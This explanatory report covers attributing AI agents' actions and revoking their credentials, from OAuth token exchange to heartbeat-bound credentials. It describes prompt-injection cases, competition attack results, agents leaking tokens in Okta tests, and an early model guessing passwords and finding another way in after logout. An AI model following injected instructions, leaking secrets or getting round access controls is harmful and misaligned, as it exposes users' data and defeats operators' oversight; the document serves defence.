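# Attributing AI agents' actions and revoking their credentials to limit damage

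## What attribution and revocation are for

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with limited human supervision. It needs credentials to act on other systems. These are keys, tokens or certificates that prove its identity or permissions. Attribution means establishing which agent took an action, under whose authority and on what instruction. Revocation means withdrawing a credential or permission before it expires. Security teams did both for human staff and ordinary software long before agents existed. Agents make both harder because they choose their own steps as they work and may take instructions from text that strangers wrote.

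Suppose an office assistant can read an employee's email and send files from the company's shared drive. The employee is its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. A message arrives that looks like a supplier's newsletter but contains a hidden line of text with instructions to find the folder of contracts and send it to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the message, treats the hidden line as instructions, searches the drive and sends the contracts. This is called prompt injection, where text in a message, file or web page makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 gives nearly the same example. The attacker didn't have to break a password, because every call the agent made to the drive and the mail server carried a valid credential, and each service had good grounds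 to accept it.

Those credentials came from an issuer, the server that grants and can revoke them. Issuers usually follow OAuth, a standard for granting software limited access to an account. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes OAuth as the main method of authorizing agents under the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. When the employee first connected the assistant to her mailbox, she approved a set of permissions and the issuer gave the agent two tokens. Services accept the access token, which is usually short-lived, as permission to act. The refresh token lasts longer, and the agent presents it only to the issuer, to get a new access token when the old one expires. A gateway between the agent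 and its tools checks the access token before a tool call goes through.

Whether a gateway detects a revocation depends on how it checks tokens. A self-checked token contains the agent's identity, its permissions, an expiry time and the issuer's digital signature over all three. The gateway checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, so the check is fast and works even when the issuer is down, but it can't detect a revocation. If the token lasts an hour and the issuer revokes it after ten minutes, the gateway goes on accepting it for another fifty, unless the operator sends the gateway a list of revoked tokens or replaces the signing key. A looked-up token is only a reference, typically a random string. The gateway queries the issuer on each call to check that the token is still valid, so the first call after revocation fails. This adds a query to every call and makes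 every call depend on reaching the issuer. Operators often let the gateway reuse an answer for a few minutes, during which it may still accept a revoked token.

In the email case, revoking only the refresh token stops the agent from getting new access tokens. But if the access token it already holds is self-checked, the agent can keep sending contracts until that token expires.

### Four failures behind the same valid token

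In the email case, an attacker has hijacked an agent, which keeps using its own credential. Revoking that credential works well because every further harmful call has to use it, but revocation can't recall the contracts already sent. If the operator then issues a new credential and restarts the agent on the same inbox, the agent will read the attacker's message again. Attribution therefore has to trace the action to the message that carried the instruction, as well as to the agent. The mail server's log correctly records that this agent sent these files for this employee, but that doesn't establish who is to blame or how to fix the problem.

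If a thief copies an agent's credential and uses it from another machine, shutting down the agent does not stop the thief's calls. Stopping them requires revoking the credential. If the thief has the refresh token, revoking only the access token is not enough, because the thief can use the refresh token to request another. Attribution must establish whether the agent made the calls. The token identifies the agent no matter who presents it, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the network address behind the calls or the absence of matching steps in the agent's own record.

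The attacker is sometimes the user, such as an employee who tells an uncompromised agent to gather private information on colleagues. The model may or may not refuse. When Anthropic ran 61 malicious requests ten times each against Opus 5 working as a coding agent, the model refused 89% of the time. It refused 93.75% of the time on 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer. Neither test included the extra safeguards that a finished product may add. Revoking the agent's credential stops that agent, but the same person can start another, so the operator also has to withdraw the person's right to delegate. Attribution must show whether the instruction came from the user. The token is not enough to establish this, because it is the same if the agent got the instruction from a poisoned message. Without other evidence, a dishonest user can blame prompt injection, and an innocent user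 can look guilty.

An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker's involvement. After being accidentally logged out of a service during an evaluation, an early version of Opus 5 tried common passwords and then found another, open way in. Anthropic calls such cases very rare, and reports that attempts to get around its safety classifiers or network restrictions occurred in under 0.01% of the completions it monitored. Revocation would have done little in the password case because the agent had no valid login when it began guessing. The operator would have had to close the open route or stop the agent outright. If an agent oversteps with a credential it does hold, revoking that credential works as it does for a hijack. Attribution has to show that no user, message or web page asked for the action, and only a record of what the agent read can support that conclusion. Without that record,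 the operator may spend days looking for a nonexistent intruder.

### How far prevention reaches

Attribution and revocation would matter less if developers could make agents immune to prompt injection. They have made real progress, but no model is immune yet. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to provoke, so the paper describes these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

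Those models were from 2025. Anthropic ran a later comparison using 1,130 attacks from a benchmark that builds on the competition. It estimates the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts at 2.0% for Opus 5, 5.5% for its predecessor and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking deserves more caution than the finding that no model scored zero, because Anthropic ran the comparison itself and reached its rivals' models through their public endpoints.

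The best result for the defence comes from browsers. Anthropic tried ten attacks in each of 129 test environments, and none succeeded against Opus 5 with its strongest safeguards on. Zero in 129 is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of around 2%, even without allowing for attacks unlike those in the test, though The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* may be right about that product. In Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker with 200 attempts per scenario still succeeded in 4 of 40 scenarios with a filter for injected text switched on.

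Better attackers also undo some of the gains in resistance to prompt injection. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues set cooperating AI agents to search for injections in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 tries at each. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven models they tested, resisted every attempt in 66 scenarios. Three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) did so in only one scenario each. The attacking model made a large difference. Within the first 150 tries, Argon resisted practically everything that smaller Gemini models produced, but only 87% when Argon itself led the attack.

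In that experiment, Google had switched off the defences that surround its models in products, and the injected instructions asked for harmless, irrelevant actions, whereas a model might have refused harmful ones. Argon's 34 failures therefore do not predict how often thieves will succeed. They do show that even a strong model will follow instructions in the data it reads if the attacker is capable and persistent.

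OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to disappear completely, and compared it to scams and social engineering, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned the same month that developers may never fully mitigate it. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) that the problem persists because a language model processes its operator's rules, the user's request and any retrieved text as one sequence, and no mechanism reliably enforces which of them takes priority.

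An agent may recognise a danger and still not avoid it. In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) describe tests by Okta, a company that sells identity controls, on the open-source agent platform OpenClaw. A tester chatting with an agent over Telegram asked for the refresh token to a test Gmail account. The agent posted the token in the chat, then warned that exposing it there was a security risk and that the user should revoke it and generate a new one. The advice was correct, but the token would stay usable until somebody revoked it.

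In another Okta test, the premise was that an attacker had taken over the user's Telegram account. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed to keep a token out of the chat and displayed it in a window on the user's computer. After a restart cleared its context, the agent took a screenshot of the desktop on request and posted it to the chat with the token visible. Attribution would be difficult here because the attacker and the user appear as the same account in the agent's record. A third agent, asked only to fill in a form on a mock website, put its entire store of passwords and keys into the email field. It ran on a small model without the usual safety restrictions, which few companies would choose for this work. The tests establish that such leaks happen, but they give little evidence of how often, since Okta published demonstrations without rates and has a product to sell.

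### Exposure time

When prevention fails, much of the damage depends on how long the agent, or whoever stole its credentials, can keep acting. Exposure time runs from the first harmful action to the last. It consists of detection, decision and the revocation window.

Detection lasts until a person or a monitoring system notices that something is wrong. In the email case that could take a while, because the employee sees only a tidy summary of her inbox. In 34 of the 41 scenarios in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also passed a check, which normally required the reply to give the user no sign of the attack. Agent interfaces usually offer a history of tool calls as well, but the researchers consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

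Next, someone has to work out what has happened and decide what to cut off, so attribution is useful during an incident as well as after it. Revoking the agent's access token is a sensible response if the agent has been hijacked, but a poor one if a refresh token has been stolen. An operator who cannot tell which has happened must either wait or revoke everything, which stops a good deal of legitimate work.

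The revocation window runs from that decision until the last action any service accepts under the old authority. It can be close to zero with looked-up tokens, but with self-checked tokens it can last as long as the token does, which is one reason to keep lifetimes short. Practice on much of this is still unsettled. The NIST draft asks industry, among other things, how to revoke agents' keys, how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorization, and what can limit the harm after an injection has succeeded.

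### Whether narrow permissions would do instead

Some specialists would rather put the effort into limiting what agents can access. NHIMG, an industry group concerned with the accounts and keys that software uses, objects that revocation is reactive, because it stops activity under way but doesn't correct the original mistake of granting too much access. The group cites a figure of 97% of software identities having excessive privileges. If the office assistant had been unable to send files outside the company, the hidden line would have achieved nothing and the operator would have had nothing to revoke. Kirk and Daly similarly argue that an agent cannot leak a secret it never received. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it. Many deployments could surely separate the two permissions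 now.

The objection is right about priorities, but revocation is still needed because an agent can do harm within its permitted scope. In one of the competition's scenarios, a fake marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Marking messages as read is one of the most modest permissions an email assistant can have, and the harmful call looks exactly like the innocent ones. Fogel told Infosecurity Magazine that lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already on the list.

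Operators also cannot always tell in advance how narrowly to limit an agent's permissions. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user hands over authority, since the agent may discover which file or tool it needs only after seeing earlier results. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored article, says that pilot projects have failed because their agents were too constrained to be useful. NHIMG advises operators to assume that they will still need revocation as a backstop, and cites a finding that only 20% of organisations have a formal process for retiring and revoking the keys that software uses.

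Narrow permissions also make revocation less disruptive. An operator can withdraw a credential that covers one agent and one task without affecting anything else. If an assistant uses an employee's own login, the operator must either let it keep running or lock the employee out of her account.

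## Giving each agent its own identity

An operator can stop one agent without disturbing the others only if that agent has its own credential, and many agents don't have one. Organisations run agents under four arrangements, and the first two are common mainly because they take the least work to set up.

| Arrangement | What a service's log shows | What the operator must shut down to stop one agent | Cost to run |
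|---|---|---|---|
| One key shared by several agents | The name of the key | The key, and with it every agent that uses it | Almost nothing until something goes wrong |
| Agent logged in as its user | The user's name | The user's login | Almost nothing until something goes wrong |
| One identity per agent | The agent, plus the user if the token names both | That agent, in all its running copies | An issuer, a registration step and an owner for each agent |
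| One identity per running instance | The particular run | That run alone | Automatic issuing, and a record linking each run to its agent |

### Shared keys and borrowed logins

Suppose a company runs five agents on its customer database. One answers support emails, one drafts invoices, one corrects addresses, one chases late payments and one writes a weekly sales report. A developer gave all five the same API key, a fixed string that a program sends with each request. The database's log later shows an export of 40,000 customer records. The entry records only the time, the request and the name of the key, so the request could have come from any of the five agents or from someone who stole the key.

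Revoking the key stops the export, but it also stops the support replies, the invoices and everything else the five agents were doing. To restart, the operator has to create a new key, install it in the agents and decide which one to leave out. If the operator has only that log to go on and chooses at random, the agent that caused the trouble gets the new key four times in five. The operator could instead shut down only a suspect agent's process, but a copy of the key would still work.

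Five separate keys would have put a different name on each agent's calls and let the operator revoke one agent's key without cutting off the other four. Each key could also have had narrower permissions. A shared key must permit everything that any of the five agents needs, so the report writer can overwrite addresses even though it only needs read access.

Giving each agent its own static key is still a poor way to identify it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft standard by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) from companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, advises against using static keys for agents at all. According to the draft, such a key conveys no identity, usually lasts a long time, is hard to replace and works for anyone who holds it. People also often leave these keys readable in configuration files, notes and logs, according to NIST's *Back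 to the Future*, a post that draws on public comments about agent identity.

The same post describes agents using a person's login as a common pattern. Some people give an agent their password, and some developers run a coding agent on a laptop under their own account. If that agent deletes a folder, the record shows that the developer deleted it. The developer may be unable to prove that the agent did it, and someone who deleted a folder themselves can blame their agent.

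Giving agents their own identities is harder for services that deal with the public than for employers, because these services don't control the agent and may not be able to tell it from its user. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for logins, is exploring ways to issue agents their own authenticators bound to a user's identity, but the work is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

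### One identity per agent, or one per run

Kasselman and colleagues would require every agent to have exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as that identity exists. An investigator can then follow one agent through months of logs from different services. But if the office assistant runs as 300 copies that share an identity, one for each employee, withdrawing that identity stops all 300. This is appropriate when the software they share has a fault, but excessive when a malicious email has hijacked only one copy.

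Giving each running copy of an agent its own identity lets the operator stop one copy without stopping the others. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic, applies this idea to platforms that host many agent instances for each customer. The platform gives every agent an opaque identifier that it never assigns to another. If identifiers were reused, an old log entry could point to an agent that had nothing to do with the action.

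*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) goes further and has each agent create its own identifier. The agent generates a pair of cryptographic keys when it starts, preferably a new pair for each session, and derives its name from the public key. Nobody has to register the agent first, so this works for agents that exist for only a few minutes. However, the name proves only that two requests came from the same key holder, not who built the agent or who runs it. The protocol has optional fields for the model and the operator, and lets the server require the user to approve a particular agent beforehand.

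The sensible choice for most companies is probably to give each agent a stable identity and number each run under it, so that an operator can stop a single run or the whole agent. However, every new run then depends on reaching the issuer, and the record linking runs to agents has to be kept after the runs end.

### Putting the user and the agent in one token

Giving each agent its own identity may still not identify the person an agent acts for. Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of the security company Token Security, gives an example in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*. A support ticket asks for new login details for administrator account 91024. An intake agent copies the account number and passes the job to a second agent, which has permission to reset any customer's credentials. Both agents are genuine and do their jobs, but neither checks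 whether the sender has any right to that account, because the customer's identity reached the second agent only as text.

A token can carry that identity instead. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways of acting for someone. With impersonation, the token names only the user, so the service that receives it can't tell that anyone else is involved. With delegation, the token names both the user and the agent, so the agent keeps its own identity.

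In the case of the office assistant, the employee signs in and the assistant receives a token that represents her. It sends this to the issuer as the subject token, together with its own token as the actor token, and names the service it wants to reach. The issuer checks both tokens and decides whether its policy allows this agent to act for this employee. If so, it returns a new token. Its contents might look like this, with the notes on the right added for explanation:

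```
{
  "iss": "company-login",               // issuer that signed the token
  "sub": "employee-4417",               // subject: the user
  "act": { "sub": "office-assistant" }, // actor: the agent acting for her
  "aud": "shared-drive",                // service that should accept it
  "scope": "files.read",                // what it permits
  "exp": 1791382500,                    // expiry, in seconds since 1970
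  "cnf": { "jkt": "9fK2..." }           // fingerprint of the agent's key
}
```

The shared drive can now record that the office assistant read a file for employee 4417. SC Media contrasts this kind of entry with the one left by a static key, which says that some service account called the expenses system. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's name in a different field, "client_id", and keep the user in "sub". Either layout works if the service logs both names. In Apelblat's example, the second agent could compare the subject with the owner of account 91024. A stranger who had never signed in would have no subject token, so the reset should stop there.

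The issuer's signature on these fields shows that the agent had permission to act for this employee, but not whether the request for this file came from her or from malicious instructions in an email. The issuer can get better evidence by asking her to approve the specific action on her phone. Kasselman and colleagues insist that a click in the agent's own window is not enough until the issuer has turned it into a recorded grant. But approvals are weak evidence too when people receive so many requests that they start approving them without reading, as NIST warns.

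A missing actor field does not prove that a human acted alone, because Jones and colleagues make the actor token optional and let the issuer decide whether the new token names both parties. When the field does contain a name, it doesn't show whether the actor is an AI agent or an ordinary script. Existing specifications lack a consistent way to label the type of actor, so McGuinness (2026) proposes one in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*.

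The evidence gets weaker still when one agent passes work to another. The issuer can nest an earlier actor inside the current one to produce a readable delegation chain, but Sweeney notes that RFC 8693 treats those earlier names as informational only. A compromised agent in the middle can submit a subject token from one delegation and an actor token from another, and the issuer may then sign a token describing a chain that never existed. The standard's working group learned of this flaw in February 2026. Sweeney proposes a signed receipt for every handover. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six formats for declaring or verifying the chain. Token exchange also does not tightly link the old token to the new one, which complicates revocation along a chain.

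### Binding the token to a key

An ordinary access token works for whoever presents it, including a thief who has copied it from a log. The last field in the example above guards against this by tying the token to a private key, which the thief would also need. RFC 9449, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), defines this method, known as DPoP.

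The agent creates a key pair and keeps the private half. When it requests a token, it proves that it holds the private key, and the issuer writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With every call, the agent signs a fresh statement containing the type of request and the address it is going to. The gateway checks that the signature is valid, the public key matches the fingerprint in the token, and the statement matches the call. A thief who has only the token can't produce the signature, so the call fails.

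A thief who can also read the private key, for example from a file next to the token, can still use the token. Keeping the key in a security chip prevents the thief from copying it, because the chip signs on request but doesn't release the key. Binding doesn't protect against a hijacked agent, though. The agent signs the statement for an attacker's request just as it would for its user's, and every check passes because the agent did make the call.

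Binding a token to a key is still useful for attribution. If the key can't leave the machine, a request with a valid signature probably didn't come from someone using a copied token elsewhere, so investigators can concentrate on what the agent had read and what else was running on the machine. Malicious software there may be able to request signatures without having access to the key itself.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system designed to limit what either attacker can get signed. A separate program holds a different hardware-protected key for each combination of agent and service. It signs only for processes that it launched itself, although Ganesan admits that some platforms can't verify this reliably. The software around the model takes the service's address from the live connection, so an attacker who controls the model's output can't obtain a signature for another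 site. A person also uses their existing login passkey to sign a mandate, which states which services the agent may use and which actions it may take. Ganesan hasn't built a full implementation, and accepts that an injected instruction can still misuse whatever the mandate permits.

### Workload identities

An agent also has to prove its identity when it first asks for a token. A password stored in its configuration would be the kind of static secret the token was meant to replace. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, avoids this for workloads (running pieces of software). It names each workload with its organisation's domain and a path, such as "agents/office-assistant".

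When the agent starts, a provisioning service gathers evidence about it from the surrounding platform, such as which machine it is on and how it was deployed. If the evidence satisfies the operator's policy, the service issues a short-lived credential under that name and replaces it automatically before it expires, so nobody has to paste a secret into a file. Kasselman and colleagues add a rule that the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials, which only the program around the model should handle. That rule would have kept the refresh token out of the Telegram chat in Okta's test.

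SPIFFE also has gaps. Some of its credentials are certificates tied to a private key, but one format is a plain token that works for anyone who copies it. An agent usually presents its certificate while setting up an encrypted connection, and a proxy that ends that connection and opens another can hide the agent's identity from the service behind it. Kasselman and colleagues therefore also describe ways for an agent to sign individual requests. Another gap is that a workload identity identifies software, not the user. Ganesan finds that such systems don't provide for a human approver and are poorly suited to developers' laptops. A company that wants both the agent and the user in its logs can have the agent identify itself to the issuer through SPIFFE and then use OAuth for the user's permission.

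### Proposals for verifiable delegation

Inside one company, the service and the agent usually trust the same issuer. An airline or a hospital can't count on that when somebody else's agent calls it. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue that such a service should be able to verify that the caller is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person granted the permissions it is using.

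In their scheme, the user signs in to an identity provider, registers the agent there and issues a delegation token. An ID token, which everyday logins already produce, describes the user. An agent-ID token describes the agent and can list its abilities and limits. The user signs the delegation token, which contains references to the other two tokens, such as cryptographic hashes, so that swapping in a different user or agent would be detectable. The delegation token also states the scope of the delegation and its expiry time or an address for checking whether the user has revoked it.

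In one of the paper's examples, a physician's agent logs in to a medical portal with basic credentials, and the portal treats it as able to do everything a physician can. The agent can't process video, so it produces a diagnosis without using a specialist's recorded assessment, and the physician overlooks its standard warning that it did not use everything available. If the agent's token had listed this limitation, the portal could have asked for a human review.

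In token exchange the issuer vouches for the delegation, whereas here the user signs it herself. Her signature is better evidence of what she agreed to, but ordinary people would need signing keys. One way to supply them would be to use existing passkeys, as Ganesan does. South and colleagues also consider verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that an agent can show without relying on one central provider or revealing more than a service needs. However, developers would have to rebuild the well-tested support for refreshing and revoking tokens that today's login systems have.

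South and colleagues would enforce permissions through machine-readable rules about files and services, since they consider instructions in a prompt too unreliable on their own. A model could turn a sentence such as "project files, but not the finance folders" into rules for the user to correct and approve. They leave the question of how reliably models do this to future work. *Provable Authority* (2026) moves the decisive check to the moment of the transaction. Its protocol looks up the agent's authority in the same organisational record that governs human delegates, reserves the amount against spending limits and only then issues a single-use credential.

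### Standards still in progress

In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask industry about many of these choices, including which facts an agent's identity must include, whether that identity should be permanent or last for one task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. They also ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources of differing sensitivity. The proposed project covers agents inside enterprises, where the operator controls both the agents and the systems they use. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, at least at first.

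NIST took comments until 2 April 2026, and its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since released a summary of them. The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI". In November 2026 the page still listed the project as soliciting comments, with a project description to follow. The concept paper's promised practice guide, with working examples built in NIST's laboratories, is therefore some way off.

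The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth's specifications, is further along but far from finished. It has published token exchange and DPoP as proposed standards, but most of the agent-specific documents are Internet-Drafts, which expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them. The IETF's working group on workload identity has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and had replaced it with a working-group version by September 2026. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, which can still change.

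The drafts by Carleton, Sweeney, Prasad and McGuinness are individual proposals without that backing. McGuinness's version expires on 1 November 2026, and the one by Prasad and colleagues expires on 17 December. Sweeney counts several dozen individual drafts on parts of the problem, and reports that the IETF gave its OAuth group a new charter in June 2026 that explicitly covers agents acting for users. An operator who needs something now can build on OAuth, DPoP and SPIFFE, but the fields that describe agents will probably change.

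### What an agent register must hold

An agent's name in a log helps only if someone can look it up in a register. The office assistant's entry should name a person as its owner, and the company should name a new owner when that person changes jobs. The entry should state the agent's purpose specifically enough to check. Apelblat considers "help the sales team" too vague and wants the systems an agent may touch, the actions it may take and what may trigger them. The entry should also list every service the agent reaches and every credential it uses, with each credential's identifier, issuer and storage location but not the secret itself.

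It should also list who may shut the agent down. Someone on duty, not just the owner, needs the authority to do this before explaining why, because the owner may be asleep when the export starts.

Keeping such a register current is harder than designing it. Business users create many agents without involving a security team, and NIST notes that agents on individual laptops are hard to include in a central list. Booth and colleagues are considering SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems, as one way to update and revoke agents' identities.

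Token Security found that 65.4% of the agentic chatbots it examined had never been used but still held live credentials, and that 51% of the chatbots' external actions relied on credentials hard-coded in their configuration instead of OAuth. Apelblat told Help Net Security that a fixed key is still the fastest way to make a demonstration work, especially for people who know only passwords and API keys. Token Security sells products for managing agent identities, which is a reason for some caution about the exact percentages.

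Ganesan cites an analysis of a different sample that supports the same conclusion. Of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. Ganesan also cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for this protocol, 2,117 of which were valid.

The unused chatbots are the easiest of these problems to fix because nobody depends on them. A register that records when each agent last ran would help the operator find them. The operator then has to revoke each chatbot's credentials as well as delete it.

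## Limiting how long a credential lasts

Expiry would have ended those unused chatbots' access without anyone having to find them. It also works at gateways that rely on self-checked tokens and so can't detect a revocation, because it doesn't require sending them a message. Websites have the same difficulty with the certificates that prove their identity. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues these certificates for free, made a version lasting 160 hours generally available in January 2026. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) gives the unreliability of revocation as one reason for offering it.

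Kasselman and colleagues' draft standard requires every agent credential to have an explicit expiry time, and it treats short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) compares three protocols for communication between agents and finds that none enforced token expiry. Some tokens stayed valid for hours, long enough for a thief to repeat a hotel booking many times.

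To stop an agent that renews its credential automatically, the operator must send one message telling the issuer to refuse the next renewal, but doesn't have to contact every gateway as well.

### Counting calls instead of minutes

How much an agent can do before its token expires depends on its speed as well as on the clock. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, gives a simple bound for a token that nobody can cancel early:

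unauthorised operations ≤ call rate × token lifetime

With a token that lasts 60 seconds, a person making one request a second can make 60 unauthorised requests, while software making 10,000 calls a second can make 600,000. Few agents work that fast while a language model is choosing each step, but an agent can write a script that makes thousands of calls, and a thief with a copied token doesn't need to run a model.

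Parakhin, who works for Okta, proposes a credential that runs out after a fixed number of operations. If the number is 50, the agent can make 50 calls before it has to ask the issuer for a new credential. If the issuer revokes the agent's permission after the 20th call, the agent can still make 30 more, and the issuer then refuses to renew. In the worst case, the agent has just renewed and can make all 50. A faster agent uses up its calls sooner but doesn't get more of them. By contrast, a rate limit of 50 calls a minute slows the agent but lets it continue for as long as its token is valid.

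The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, had suggested credentials of this kind in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), arguing that time limits work poorly for fast agents. Parakhin compared the idea with three other methods in simulations, each run ten times. The table gives the average number of unauthorised operations.

| How the agent loses its permission | Sales agent | Bank payments | Sudden burst |
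|---|---|---|---|
| The issuer notifies agents at once | 500 | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| The agent checks at intervals | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| The credential expires after a set time | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| The credential expires after a set number of operations | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The sales agent made 100 calls in each unit of simulated time, and its credential had 60 units left when the issuer revoked it. The results of 6,000 and 50 follow directly from those settings, so they confirm the arithmetic but aren't evidence from real systems. The burst scenario favors the count limit because the time-limited credential was set to last 3,000 units and the simulation stopped after 300, so the credential never expired. A shorter lifetime would have narrowed the gap.

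The bank scenario is more informative because the count limit wasn't the most effective method there. Ten agents in a chain of delegation acted slowly and at random, each with its own allowance of 60 operations. Notifying them at once worked best, and the count limit did slightly worse than the time limit. A count limit is therefore mainly useful for fast agents, and Parakhin recommends it for any that exceed about ten operations a second. With a smaller allowance, an agent has to contact the issuer more often: for 2% of its calls at 50 operations per credential, and for 10% at 10.

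### The arithmetic of exposure

Limiting a credential by time or by number of calls helps only once somebody decides to revoke it. Until then, the issuer has no reason to refuse a hijacked agent's renewal requests, so the agent can keep getting another hour or another 50 calls.

Suppose a hijacked agent makes five harmful calls a second and the operator takes ten minutes to notice. By then the agent has made 3,000 calls. The operator immediately tells the issuer to stop renewing the agent's credential, but the gateway checks only the expiry time, so the current credential works until it expires. In the worst case, the agent renewed it just before the operator's decision and can use it for almost its full lifetime. The heartbeat scheme described below aims for the 40-second window in the table.

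| Credential | Calls before detection | Further calls, worst case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 3,000 | 18,000 | 21,000 |
| Five-minute certificate | 3,000 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| 40-second window | 3,000 | 200 | 3,200 |
| 50-call credential | 3,000 | 50 | 3,050 |

Cutting the revocation window from an hour to 40 seconds makes it 90 times shorter but reduces total harmful calls by a factor of only about 6.6, because most of the remaining calls happen before detection. Shortening the window from an hour to five minutes prevents 16,500 calls, and shortening it further to 40 seconds prevents another 1,300. With the five-minute certificate, detecting the problem five minutes earlier would prevent 1,500 calls, as many as instant revocation would.

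Very short windows become more valuable as detection gets faster. If the operator noticed after one minute, the total would be 18,300 for the one-hour token and 500 for the 40-second window, a factor of about 37. An operator whose monitoring takes hours should probably speed it up first and settle for credential lifetimes of a few minutes.

### Credentials that need a heartbeat

When an operator shuts down an agent, other agents it launched may keep running. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has sent out 50 sub-agents to patch a company's software. The main agent starts producing patches with security flaws and the operator stops it, but the sub-agents have one-hour tokens and keep deploying the bad code.

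Deochake's protocol makes each child agent's credential depend on a regular signed message from its parent, the agent that launched it. This message is the heartbeat. With the recommended settings, the protocol works as follows:

1. The parent creates a signing key for the child and gives it a credential. The credential contains a fingerprint calculated from the child's name and the parent's public heartbeat key. The gateway stores its own copy of that public key.
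2. The parent divides time into numbered intervals of ten seconds. In each interval it signs the interval's number, combined with its public key, and sends the result to its children. The whole message is about 168 bytes long.
3. When a child wants to use a tool, the gateway sends it a random number. The child signs this together with the latest heartbeat, and returns its signature, the heartbeat and its credential.
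4. The gateway compares the heartbeat's interval number with its own clock and rejects the call if the heartbeat is more than three intervals old. It also checks the parent's signature, the fingerprint and the child's signature. It can do all this without contacting the parent or the issuer.

When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop too. The children can go on using the last one only until it is too old, so nobody has to find them or send them a message. The bound on the revocation window is:

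revocation window ≤ freshness limit + heartbeat interval + clock error

With a freshness limit of 30 seconds, an interval of ten seconds and a clock error of one second, the bound is their sum, 41 seconds. The interval is included because the gateway counts in whole intervals, so a heartbeat signed at the start of one interval stays acceptable until the end of the third interval after it, 40 seconds later.

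The parent can also cut off one child by no longer sending it heartbeats. This is a weaker control, because the parent signs the same heartbeat for all its children. An excluded child that gets a copy from a sibling can still pass the gateway's checks.

### What the heartbeat tests found

With these settings, Deochake measured a window of 39.2 seconds, compared with a theoretical 40. The paper's headline claim of a 90-fold improvement compares 40 seconds with the one-hour lifetime of an OAuth token. But 40 seconds is only 7.5 times shorter than the lifetime of a five-minute certificate, which operators can use without adopting a new protocol.

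Deochake also ran the protocol with agents based on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small OpenAI model, using settings that gave a 20-second bound. In one test, five agents kept calling tools after the experimenter killed their parent. With one-hour OAuth tokens, they made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds Deochake tracked them, and their tokens would have worked for almost another hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. The agents made about four calls a second in both cases, so heartbeats didn't slow them down before the cut-off.

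The largest of these tests had 49 agents in four levels. Killing the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds. In a smaller test with three levels, the last agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the 8-second bound. Deochake counts this as a pass, and a small measurement delay might explain the excess, but the bound isn't exact in practice.

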